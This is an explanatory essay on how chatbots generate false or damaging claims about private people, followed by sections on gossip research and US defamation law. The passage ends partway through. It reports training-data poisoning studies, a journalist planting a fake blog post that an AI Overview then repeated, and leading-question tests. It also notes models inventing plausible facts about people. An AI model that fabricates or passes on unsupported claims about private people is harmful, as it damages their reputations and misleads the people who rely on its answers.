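# Chatbot Claims About Private Individuals: Gossip, Defamation and the Harm Between Them

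## How a chatbot comes to make claims about a private person

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers questions with text generated by a large language model, often after searching the web. Some of those questions are about private individuals, people who hold no public office, are not famous and have not chosen to take part in a public dispute. The chatbot's claims about them may be false, half true, insinuating, or true but damaging. Two older concepts, gossip and defamation, each cover some of these claims. Gossip is evaluative talk between a speaker and a hearer about someone absent, and it can be true or false. Defamation is the legal wrong of communicating a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Both concepts developed around human speakers. A language model produces statements differently, and how it does so affects which statements are false and whom they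 are about.

Marta Lind, an invented example, keeps the books at a school. An employer who is thinking of hiring her asks a chatbot whether she is honest with money. Here are six answers the employer might get.

| Answer | What the chatbot outputs | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | A court convicted her of embezzlement. | Invented. There was no such case. |
| B | She had treatment for alcohol dependence. | True, but long past. |
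| C | "Colleagues find her evasive." | A damaging suggestion with no source and nothing definite to check. |
| D | "Forum posts allege she took money." | The posts exist. The allegation is false. |
| E | She has a criminal conviction. | The conviction is real and belongs to another Marta Lind. |
| F | A court ordered her to repay funds. | True and recent. |

The employer, who is the hearer here, cannot tell the invented conviction from the real court order by the wording, because both appear in the same fluent prose. Although Answer C looks the mildest, *AI Gossip* (2025) gives similar remarks, that someone is unreliable or difficult to work with, as examples of what could hurt a person's job prospects.

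### What a model retains from its training text

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts the model until it assigns sensible probabilities to each possible next word, given the words so far. To produce an answer, the program draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It does not look up Marta Lind in a file at any point. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes the model as holding a mass of statistical associations, each of which can be written as a person, a property and a value, such as (Marta Lind, occupation, bookkeeper). A strong association reappears in answers and works much like a remembered fact. Where the association is weak or missing, the probabilities still favour whatever tends to follow in similar sentences. When a bookkeeper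 is in the news, it is often because money went missing, which is one plausible explanation for answer A.

Strong associations can also be false. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. In a task about capital cities, with a training dose of 1,000 documents, eight models gave the planted answer to 95.8–100% of direct questions. A second case used misleading Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the posts kept asserting that people had been arrested for arson even after they no longer reproduced the posts' inflated number. The misleading wording alone was enough to produce assertions of arrests, even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24. So a model can keep repeating an accusation after losing the details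 that would let a reader check it. Nobody posts a thousand documents about a school bookkeeper, though, and a web search is the likelier source of answer D.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of why a gap in the data produces an error instead of an admission of ignorance. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates without support in its sources. The paper's argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from other words, but it cannot infer a person's birthday from text about other people.

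Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of people who each appear once. The last two are "singletons", so the singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing found that this rate estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern someone not yet mentioned. A model that imitates the source well will reproduce that mix, so it will state birthdays for people whose birthdays it never received, when only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

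The theorem makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the model's error rate, sr the singleton rate, |E| the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between how often the model outputs statements it rates as likely and how often such statements occur in the training data. Ten statements are far too few for the formula, because the correction terms swamp it. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the corrections take off about half a percentage point and one and a half points. At least 18% of the birthday answers will be wrong, less whatever δ amounts to. And δ tends to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its score by simply rescaling its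 probabilities.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) stated the first version of this result. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover users' questions and the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates the core result that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate at which facts are missing from its training data.

The bound uses singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, to estimate how much is missing from the data altogether. The errors fall among the missing facts, not the singletons themselves. For private people, these gaps matter more than the average error rate. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because thousands of pages repeat it. Marta Lind might appear in a staff list and one newsletter, so nearly everything about her is either a singleton or absent.

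The bound is uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer, which makes the term 2/|E| equal to 2. Convictions are also somewhat predictable, since most people have none. On this theory, "Does Marta Lind have a criminal record?" is therefore a less dangerous question than "What happened with Marta Lind at the school?", which has many possible wrong answers.

The theorem also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers put models through a second stage, post-training, partly to move them in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, guessing can only help, so a developer who tunes a model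 for high scores also tunes it to guess.

### Known names and unknown names

Post-training does leave a chatbot with some restraint on making claims about private people, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic have observed part of how that restraint works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they examined one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method identifies "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how one feature strengthens or suppresses another.

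This model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that is on from the start pushes it towards stating that it has too little information. When a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities becomes active and suppresses that circuit, so the model answers. When the question is about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, nothing suppresses the circuit and the model declines. To test this account, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during a question about Michael Batkin, and the model answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

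The same error can occur without any tampering when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The known-entity feature still activates and suppresses the default refusal, so the model generates something plausible. Inside the network, recognizing a name is separate from having information about the person, and only recognition controls the refusal.

This suggests that Marta Lind is safest if her name is completely unfamiliar to the model. She is at more risk if the name is partly familiar, because several women share it or because it resembles a celebrity's. This is an inference, since Anthropic studied one model and estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A pre-release test of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is consistent with it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models consistently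 refused questions about private individuals across the languages tested, except that the refusals weakened for names close to those of notable public figures.

### Web pages and namesakes

Many chatbots now supplement their training with web search. The program turns the user's question into a search query, fetches pages and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary search results, works this way. Search fills many of the gaps in a model's information that lead it to invent claims. It is also the likely source of answers B and F, where an accurate page about the right woman exists.

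It also makes answer E possible. A search for "Marta Lind" matches the name, so it can return pages about every woman who has it, which the model then has to sort. If one page gives an employer and another gives only a court and a date, the model can't tell from the text whether they concern the same person, and a fluent summary will tend to combine them. This is less of a problem for famous people, because the pages about them contain many distinguishing details. Training has a similar weakness. Staufer notes that models often group rarely mentioned individuals together, which limits how well they can reconstruct details specific to each.

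The model can produce Answer D without making a mistake, because the posts exist and the summary reports them correctly. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, showed how little it takes to plant such a source when he published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship that he had supposedly won. A day later, Google was listing him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, with the fake contest as evidence, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. That defence is weaker for private people, because an invented post about Marta Lind may be half of what the search finds, whereas one about a celebrity would be among thousands of other pages.

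### Leading questions and changing answers

The employer in the example asked an open question. Someone with a grudge or a suspicion might instead ask why Marta Lind stole from the school, and that wording could affect the answer. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku faced a calculation it could not do and the user supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and produced intermediate steps to fit. This is only an analogy, because a hint about a cosine is very different from an accusation of theft.

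*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the next release of the Swiss model, gives more direct evidence. In a test named "Private Person Defamation", the developers used a two-stage prompt to try to lead the model into confirming a lawsuit that never happened. They ran the test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script, which they included as a language with little training text. The model rejected the false lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. Resistance to loaded questions therefore seems to come from training, and it was missing in the language with little training text.

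The same question can get different answers because the program draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. AI Overviews also vary. The Miami Herald reprint notes that the same query, made seconds apart, may produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. The subject, the absent person whom the statement is about, may therefore not see the answer that someone else saw. Marta Lind can look herself up, find nothing wrong, and still not know what the employer read.

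### How often the answers are wrong

The best-known recent accuracy figures come from a test that The New York Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Google's AI overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated them, and 91% in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did. But the overviews became harder to check over the same period, because the share of accurate ones whose linked pages did not fully support the text rose from 37% to 56%.

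Oumi says it counted an overview as accurate if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it contained. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources, and only 67% of individual claims were supported. Other AI models judged the overviews, and people checked a small sample by hand. Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied to the first point that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. The second objection still holds, and it matters for claims about private people.

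In a larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (May 2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. A language model compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited and classified 11.0% as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

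The 11% is probably too high as a measure of Google's errors, because the crawler could not read social media and a claim that rested on a Facebook post counted as unsupported. If every claim that might have had such support did have it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Differences in method also partly explain why Oumi found a higher rate, with a third of claims lacking support. Oumi compared claims with only the passages that Google had linked, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi also tested obscure trivia, which is harder than the trending news that Xu and colleagues used.

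Neither test measures claims about private people. More than half of the trending queries were about sports, and Xu and colleagues warn that rare queries may be under-represented. A more basic problem is that their study checks whether a source supports a claim, and a sourced claim can still be false. Answer D would pass if the crawler could read the forum, because the posts contain the allegation. Answer E could also pass, because a real page reports a real conviction of somebody called Marta Lind.

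Work on ordinary people's names is scarcer. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, audited eight models and built a tool that lets people probe what a model links to their own names. They measured the strength of each association, not its truth. The second half of the *Apertus 1.5* test comes closer to measuring truth, because the developers tried to elicit false biographies that would identify a real private person. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, and most of the remaining answers carried disclaimers or were too vague to identify anyone. Results varied widely between names and languages, and the report gives no percentages for them. The refusals are also weak evidence of caution about private people in particular, because the smaller version of the model went from refusing 3.6% of a set of borderline prompts to refusing 81.5% over the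 course of post-training.

The closest quantitative evidence comes from a privacy study, *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Thirty computer science researchers agreed to take part, and each system received only a participant's name and affiliation. People then checked every stated fact by hand, counting it as accurate only if it was true and clearly about the right person.

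Without web search, GPT-4o gave between three and four facts per person, and none was accurate. Its accuracy rose to 71% with search, and to 92% with search and extended reasoning. Other systems did worse under the same conditions. Perplexity, an AI search engine, reached 53% with search, and the DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen and Gemini models all stayed below 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search and reasoning, listed about 17 facts per person, and fewer than 4% of them were accurate.

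Without search, some models refused most of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of them and Qwen3 Coder refused 97%. With ordinary search, or search plus reasoning, no model refused any.

True facts about a namesake failed the check along with invented ones, so these percentages are not rates of outright falsehood. The sample of thirty people is small, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues chose academics because academics leave an unusually rich and reliable public record of papers, posts and affiliations. A school bookkeeper leaves much less for a search to find or for anyone to check an answer against.

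## What gossip is and how it carries unverified claims

Without a chatbot or a search engine, an employer with doubts about Marta Lind would probably phone someone who had worked with her, and much of the conversation would be gossip.

Under the narrow definition, gossip about an absent person must evaluate her, openly or by implication, and go beyond common knowledge. "Marta Lind works at the school" does neither. "Marta Lind is careless with receipts" meets both conditions if the hearer didn't already know it. So does "Marta Lind has never lost a receipt", because praise is also an evaluation. Neither the truth of a remark nor the quality of the evidence affects whether it is gossip, so a remark about Lind's receipts can qualify even if the speaker checked them personally.

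*Silence Is Golden* (Giardini and Wittek, 2019) uses a definition close to this one and adds that the speaker would not have said it in front of the subject. Other scholars define gossip more broadly. *Gossip, Epistemology, and Power* (Adkins, 2017) studies gossip as a way for people to learn things when they have no better one, so it includes asking questions as much as passing judgement. Adkins's essay *Gossip is a moral good* describes it as talk about someone who is not present. Psychologists tend to use equally broad definitions. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021), the subject can even be present, provided that he or she is unaware of what the others are communicating, so a remark like "Marta is on holiday this week" counts as gossip if Marta doesn't know it is being made.

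Philosophers also disagree about the role of evaluation in gossip. Robinson, in *Character, Caricature, and Gossip*, separates idle gossip from evaluative gossip, which spreads and enforces norms. Fabre (2023), in *The Morality of Gossip*, puts more weight on the speakers' attitude. In Fabre's view, two academics who discuss a colleague's troubled marriage with sadness and concern are not gossiping. They are gossiping if they discuss the same facts offhandedly, even if neither passes moral judgement, though someone reading a transcript might not be able to tell the two conversations apart.

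The narrow definition best suits questions about reputation, because talk that implies nothing good or bad about a person can hardly change what anyone thinks of her. It needs the words "by implication" because an employer may still draw a conclusion from a remark that sounds neutral, such as "She was off work for three months".

### Rumour, slander and plain information

A rumour is an unverified claim in circulation. Unlike gossip, it need not concern a person and can be about, for example, a factory closure. Fabre adds that gossip normally stays within a small conversation while rumours travel, and that gossipers present what they say as grounded in fact, whereas a rumour can survive merely because other people believe it. Slander is the legal term for spoken defamation, so unlike gossip it has to be false.

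Suppose a former colleague gave the employer the same information as the six sample answers. The invented embezzlement conviction would be gossip and possibly slander. The treatment for alcohol dependence would be gossip but not slander, since it happened. Repeating the forum allegation would be gossip that passes on a rumour. The recent court order is harder to classify. It is news to the employer and reflects badly on her, but Fabre counts only informal exchanges as gossip, which excludes testimony at a trial, for example. Mentioning the order over a drink would be gossiping, while mentioning it in a formal reference would arguably be giving information.

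### How negative everyday gossip is

Whether gossip deserves its reputation for being mostly nasty depends on how it is defined, judging by two large studies of daily talk.

Robbins and Karan (2019), in *Who Gossips and How in Everyday Life?*, drew on five studies in which 467 people wore a device that recorded snippets of their day. They counted any talk about an absent person as gossip. Participants gossiped for 52 minutes a day on average, according to the researchers' university, UC Riverside (2019), and in about 14% of their conversations, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Giardini and Wittek cite, with some scepticism, an older and much higher estimate from British pubs that people spend 60–70% of their conversations on absent third parties.

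Almost three-quarters of the recorded gossip was neutral. The rest comprised 604 negative instances, roughly one in six of all instances, and 376 positive ones. Acquaintances were the subject in 3,292 samples and celebrities in 369. Private individuals are therefore the usual subjects of human gossip, although they rarely appear in reported lawsuits.

In a diary-style study, Dores Cruz and colleagues texted 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days, asking each time about the last time the person had shared or received information about someone absent or unaware. They left the word "gossip" out of the survey to avoid putting people off. Of the 5,284 reports, participants rated 35.9% as negative, 32.6% as positive and 31.5% as neutral. Only 14.8% concerned somebody breaking a social norm or rule.

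The neutral share is less than half the share in the recordings. One likely reason is that a recorder also picks up dull remarks, while a person answering a survey reports the memorable ones. The diary method can also skew results in the other direction, because participants may leave out their nastier conversations, as the researchers acknowledge.

Under the broad definition, most gossip is not negative. The narrow definition excludes neutral talk, which raises the negative share to 62% in the recordings and 52% in the diaries. The popular belief that gossip is negative is roughly right for evaluative gossip, though still overstated.

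### From one speaker to the next

Suppose the school's caretaker sees Marta Lind put the cash box in her car on a Friday afternoon. He tells a teacher, and adds that she was probably on her way to the bank. The teacher tells a parent that Marta apparently takes the cash home. The parent tells the employer that she takes money home from school. Nobody has lied, but the teacher left out the innocent explanation and made one Friday sound like a habit, and the parent left out "apparently".

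Each loss has ordinary causes. People readily infer a lasting trait from one action, so "she did this once" becomes "she does this". Speakers leave out sources partly to be discreet. As Adkins notes, someone who shares a secret relies on the hearer to keep it, or at least to disguise where it came from. The teacher protects the caretaker by not naming him, so the parent can't ask him what he saw.

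Gossip loses some of the speaker's meaning even when it passes directly from one person to another. In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) had students write comments of up to 50 characters about how generous another player had been in a game. When writers and readers later rated how positive the same comments were, the writers' ratings accounted for only 20% of the variation in the readers' ratings. Nobody retold the comments, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly hedges such as "apparently" disappear as gossip is repeated. Long chains of retelling may also be uncommon, since about 75% of the gossip in the Dutch diaries came from first-hand experience.

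Hearers mostly believe what they are told. Participants in the diary study rated the truth of gossip they had received at 6.37 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and called 63% of it "definitely true". They may often have been right, but the study could not check. Hearers have several reasons to accept a claim without checking it. The speaker is usually a friend or someone close, and questioning a friend's word can strain the friendship. Finding out the truth takes effort. And if the claim is a warning, wrongly believing it does the hearer very little harm, because the harm falls on the subject. An employer who turns Marta Lind down over the cash box, for example, can hire someone else.

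Now suppose the employer hears the story from two parents. Before either call, the employer thinks there is about a 5% chance that she takes money, which is odds of 1 to 20. Say that a report like this is three times as likely if she takes money as if she doesn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 20, or 13%. A second, independent report raises them to 9 to 20, or 31%. But if both parents got the story from the caretaker, the second report adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 13%. The employer can't tell whether the reports are independent, because the caretaker's name was lost as the story was passed on.

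How repetition actually affects belief in gossip is less clear. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* reports that Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, found that people give more credence to gossip from several independent sources. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski cite the same work as evidence that repetition makes gossip more believable. In the diary study, neither the number of sources nor the number of repeats predicted belief, but this may be weak evidence because belief was already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

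Independent reports do help when people get them. In the 2008 experiment, 132 students decided whether to pay €1.25 so that another player would receive €2. They saw either that player's six earlier decisions, one comment by somebody who had seen those decisions, or comments by three such people. Each extra generous decision in the player's record raised the share of students who paid by 8.6 percentage points when they saw the record, by 9.8 when they saw one comment, and by 13.5 when they saw three. The researchers also planted mixed comments, and students paid significantly more often when two out of three were positive than when two were negative. They concluded that false gossip has little power while it is in the minority. However, the experiment didn't test copies of the same comment, and three copies of one false story would be a majority.

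### Gossip against direct observation

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested whether gossip matters even when people have better information. They used an earlier version of the same game, played by 14 groups of nine students. In some rounds, players saw only their partner's full record of giving and refusing. In others, they also saw a comment about the partner. Since the record was complete, the comment could add nothing about the partner's past conduct.

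Gossip affected students' choices in a game even when they could also see another player's record. According to Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth*, students who saw only the record paid 62% of the time, compared with 75% when a positive comment accompanied it and 50% when a negative one did. They acted on a comment even when another described the first one's author as a "nasty miser".

Sommerfeld and colleagues concluded that gossip has strong manipulative potential. Their experiment shows that a true record placed next to a misleading remark doesn't fully cancel the remark's effect. It does not show that gossip beats evidence, and the title of the Live Science article overstates the result. A shift of 12 or 13 points leaves most decisions unchanged, and it may be reasonable to give some weight to how another person reads the same record. The students were also playing for small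 sums with anonymous partners, and might weigh evidence more carefully when choosing a bookkeeper.

### Whether "allegedly" weakens a claim

Careful speakers signal when they cannot vouch for a claim. Journalists write "allegedly" partly to be fair and partly to protect themselves legally. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) examined whether such words change what people think of the person described.

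In the main experiment, 32 participants in Germany looked at photographs of 64 strangers while listening to a sentence about each. Half the sentences were neutral. A quarter stated something bad as fact, such as that a man had bullied his apprentice, and a quarter gave the same kind of information with a marker of doubt, such as "allegedly" or "people say". The pairing of faces and sentences varied between participants. Participants heard each sentence six times, took a 15-minute break, and then rated and judged the faces while the researchers recorded their brain activity.

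| Measure | Neutral sentence | Bad, stated as fact | Bad, marked as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likability (1–5) | 3.38 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| Share of judgements that were negative | 7% | 95% | 93% |

The small differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant. Participants were about as quick to condemn on hearsay as on fact, and a brain response linked to emotional evaluation was equally strong in both cases. A second experiment, with 24 people, repeated the result and also found that people who had "supposedly" done something admirable got nearly as much credit as those whose good deeds were stated as fact.

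Participants apparently noticed the qualifiers, because when the researchers asked directly, people rated the doubtful sentences as less trustworthy. The gap was small, though. In a separate group of 38 raters, the facts scored 6.65 on an 11-point scale and the doubtful versions 5.70. A bare sentence from an experimenter isn't very trustworthy anyway, so "allegedly" lowered trust by only about a point. A stronger warning, such as "an anonymous post claims this and nobody has confirmed it", might have a larger effect. The task also offered only a choice between "negative" and "neutral", which hides differences of degree, but the likability scale allowed for degrees and showed no difference either.

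The result suggests that "Forum posts allege she took money" could damage an employer's impression of Marta Lind almost as much as "She took money" would. But it may not apply to employers, because they have a decision to make and a reason to look into the claim, and the participants had neither.

### The dispute over gossip's worth

Gossip is unreliable and persuasive, but it has defenders. The oldest defence in social science concerns its role in group life. In a 1963 article quoted in *Brokering or Sitting Between Two Chairs?*, the anthropologist Max Gluckman called gossip a "hallmark of membership", a privilege that people extend only to those they accept. Members also learn from gossip what the group expects of them. A new teacher who hears the staff complain about a careless bookkeeper learns to be careful with receipts. But a member who never joins in may look disloyal, which gives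 people a motive to have something to tell.

Economists and psychologists make the more testable claim that gossip helps people cooperate. They usually test it with the public goods game, in which the whole group gains when members contribute money but each does better by letting the others pay. Contributions normally fall from round to round. Feinberg and colleagues (2014) found that gossip combined with ostracism promotes cooperation, since players can warn one another about free riders and then exclude them.

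This evidence is sound but limited, because the laboratory experiments made gossip unusually likely to be helpful. *The Bright and Dark Side of Gossip for Cooperation in Groups* points out that earlier experiments on helpful gossip let people gossip only to those whom the subject might exploit next, so almost any remark served as a warning. In real life, the listener may be a rival or just bored. Another experimental paper states its conclusion in its title, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. The Dutch diaries also suggest caution about treating gossip as a way to enforce norms, since 85% of the reports did not concern a broken norm.

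Even gossip about a real wrongdoer may be a poor way to deal with her. The philosopher Linda Radzik, who published "Gossip and Social Punishment" in 2016, followed it with a 2020 book giving a general account of how ordinary people punish one another. *Everyday Punishment*, Oxford Public Philosophy's review of the book, notes that people punished by their acquaintances seldom get anything like due process. The punishers may be wrong about what happened, they may have motives of their own, and they can't easily keep the penalty in proportion once others join in. Gossip also never confronts the wrongdoer, so it gives her no push to behave better. If the caretaker had asked Marta Lind about the cash box, she could have shown him the deposit slip.

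The best reply to Radzik's argument against gossip is that a hearing is sometimes unavailable. Adkins defends whisper networks, in which people with little power privately warn one another about someone powerful, as a response to institutions that fail to act. These warnings depend on the privacy that Radzik objects to, because an open accusation would expose the speaker to retaliation. Fabre, who is otherwise critical of gossip, agrees that such warnings can protect people and be morally valuable where formal procedures are missing or useless.

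Each argument is right about some cases, depending on who has power over whom and whether the speaker could have done something fairer. A junior employee who warns a colleague about a predatory manager has a strong case. The case is weak for a former colleague who tells an employer about Marta Lind's treatment for alcohol dependence, because the employer has power over Lind, and she may never learn why she didn't get the job. Fabre's main claim is that gossip can wrong its subject even when it is accurate and breaks no confidence, by failing to show the respect and concern that people owe that person.

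### What holds gossip back

Several features of human conversation limit the damage that gossip does. The evidence for them is uneven.

Gossip's small reach is its best documented feature. In the diary study, 74% of gossip involved only two people and 68% took place face to face. A claim about Marta Lind that spreads this way reaches a few dozen people at most unless someone writes it down. However, the figures describe single conversations, and the study did not track what hearers did next.

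Hearers also usually know who is talking and can allow for a grudge, but they barely do. Dores Cruz and colleagues found that belief fell by 0.05 points on the seven-point scale for each point of conflict between the speaker and the subject, and by 0.11 for each point of conflict between the speaker and the hearer. The behavior of the students who trusted the "nasty miser" is consistent with this. Knowing the source may affect whether hearers ask questions more than how much they discount what they are told. Foster (2004), in *Research on Gossip*, describes a study of early online message boards in which people demanded verifiable sources more often, seemingly to compensate for not knowing who they were dealing with.

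Gossiping can also damage the speaker's reputation. Giardini and Wittek argue that researchers have underrated this risk, since people look down on notorious gossips and a subject who finds out may retaliate. Their paper is theoretical, but the diaries contain behaviour that fits it. On a 100-point index of how much they valued each relationship, participants gave their gossip partners 71 and the subjects 48, and the gap was wider when the gossip concerned a broken norm. People seem to take the risk seriously and to be good at avoiding it by choosing hearers who won't report back. They can also disguise their motives. PsyPost's *Women's gossip disguised as concern harms reputations while protecting the gossiper* reports experiments that varied only the framing of the gossip, in which a show of concern protected the speaker but still hurt the subject. Fear of being thought a gossip can suppress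 true warnings too. Giardini and Wittek give the example of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, about whom many people knew of complaints for years before they became public.

Hearers should be able to judge whether a claim is plausible by comparing it with what they already know. This works best for claims about friends and worst for claims about strangers, because the hearer knows nothing about a stranger that could conflict with the story. *Citizens and conspiratorial anti-science beliefs*, summarising earlier work on rumours, adds that even knowledgeable hearers are less sceptical when a rumour fits what they already believed. A story about a bookkeeper and missing money is easy to believe for this reason. In the 2007 game, a comment swayed students even when they had the full record in front of them.

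Most spoken gossip leaves no record, and it is reasonable to assume that people also forget it, but the experiments described here offer little support for that assumption. Baum and colleagues measured judgements after a 15-minute break, which is far too short to show whether a bad impression fades. Forgetting could even do harm if the hearer remembers that there was something about Marta Lind and money but forgets that the story came from a caretaker who had only seen a cash box.

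Finally, the subject may get a chance to answer. In a small circle, she sometimes hears the story and can then explain, or apologise if it is true. None of these studies measured how often this happens, but it is unlikely because people who gossip wait until the subject is out of the room and prefer listeners who are not close to her. Marta Lind can produce her deposit slip only if somebody who heard the story tells her about it.

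## What defamation law requires and which gossip it leaves alone

Suppose somebody does tell Marta Lind what a neighbour has been saying about her. Whether she can sue depends partly on where she lives, because each US state has its own defamation law. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is the usual summary of those laws. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, completed it in 1977. Courts often follow it, but they don't have to.

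Under Section 558, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces in a course handout, a plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement about her, an "unprivileged publication to a third party", and fault amounting at least to negligence. She must also show "special harm", meaning a financial loss, unless her type of case doesn't require it. A claim that lacks a required element fails, even if the remark was cruel.

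### False, damaging and factual

Under section 559, a statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the estimation of the community or to deter others from dealing with her. The test concerns what other people think, so hurt feelings alone don't meet it. Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor helping to draft the next Restatement, gives an example in the American Law Institute's newsletter, *The ALI Reporter* (2026). If she phoned someone and called them a criminal, they might be very upset, but nobody else's opinion of them would have changed. Some false statements fail the test even though they reach thousands of people. In *Decker v. Princeton Packet* (1989), New Jersey's highest court rejected a claim over a mistaken newspaper report that the plaintiff had died, since people don't think less of someone for dying.

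The statement must also be false in a way that matters. Suppose a court ordered Marta Lind to repay $4,000. A neighbour who says it was $4,500 has made an immaterial mistake, but saying "they caught her stealing" is a material one, because people can be ordered to repay money for innocent reasons, such as an overpaid salary.

Often nobody can establish whether gossip is true, and then the outcome of a lawsuit depends on who has to prove it. The common law presumed that a defamatory statement was false and required the speaker to prove it true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a businessman sued a newspaper over articles alleging criminal connections. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a private figure must prove falsity when the press reports on a matter of public concern. It left open whether the same rule applies to speakers outside the press. For a private figure and a private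 matter, Lewis & Clark Law School's *Defamation*, a set of class notes, gives the old presumption as the rule. But New Jersey Courts' *Private Defamation* (2010), the state's model jury instructions, requires the plaintiff to prove falsity even then. If the neighbour claims that Marta Lind takes cash home and no records survive, Lind could win under the first rule and lose under the second.

Opinions raise a different problem, because nobody can prove them false. In 1974 the Supreme Court wrote that "there is no such thing as a false idea", and many lower courts took this to mean that anything phrased as an opinion was protected. The Court rejected that reading in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) and refused to create a separate exemption for opinion. The case concerned a sports column suggesting that a high-school wrestling coach, whom Ohio's highest court had classed as a private figure,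 had lied under oath. The Court looked at whether a statement contains or implies something that evidence could disprove, so adding "in my opinion" to an accusation of lying does not protect it.

Under the Restatement, similarly, an opinion can be defamatory if it implies that the speaker knows undisclosed damaging facts. "I wouldn't trust her with my purse" is probably safe, while "I wouldn't trust her with my purse, knowing what I know" may not be. An opinion stated along with the true facts behind it is the safest, because the hearer can judge whether it follows from them. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* says the law guards against false facts and "not contrary opinions".

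A story can therefore lose its legal protection simply because people drop details as they retell it. If the caretaker had told the teacher, "I saw her put the cash box in her car on Friday, and I think she's stealing", he would have given an opinion together with the true fact behind it. By the time the parent tells the employer that she takes money home from school, the story no longer mentions Friday or the cash box and has become a flat statement of fact that may be false.

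### About her, and heard by somebody else

The statement has to be about the plaintiff, though the speaker needn't name her. "The woman who does the books at the school" is enough if the hearer can work out who that is. This requirement can also be met if the hearer reasonably but wrongly takes the remark to be about her, as can happen when two women share a name.

Under section 577 of the Restatement, publication means any intentional or negligent communication to someone other than the subject. A comment reprinted in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *2012 Summer Candidacy Program Problem and Materials* (2012) calls it "a word of art" that includes any communication to a third person. The Appellate Court of Illinois (2022) put the threshold at "even one more person". Most gossip in the Dutch diary study passed between two people, and nearly all of that would count as publication, as would a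 conversation carelessly held beside an open door.

A few kinds of communication do not count as publication. New York exempts talk between spouses, and the New York Appellate Digest's *Communication Between Spouses Does Not Constitute Publication* (2016) reports a case in which a plaintiff won before a jury but lost on appeal for this reason. That exempts a good deal of gossip, since many people tell their partners first. New Mexico's jury instructions, in NMOneSource's *Publication*, exclude a statement heard only by someone who knows it is false, presumably because that person will think no worse of the subject. Robert Post, Lidsky's fellow drafter, says the speaker must also know what the message contains. A courier who delivers a sealed letter accusing Marta Lind of theft has therefore not published it.

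### Fault, and what it means to be private

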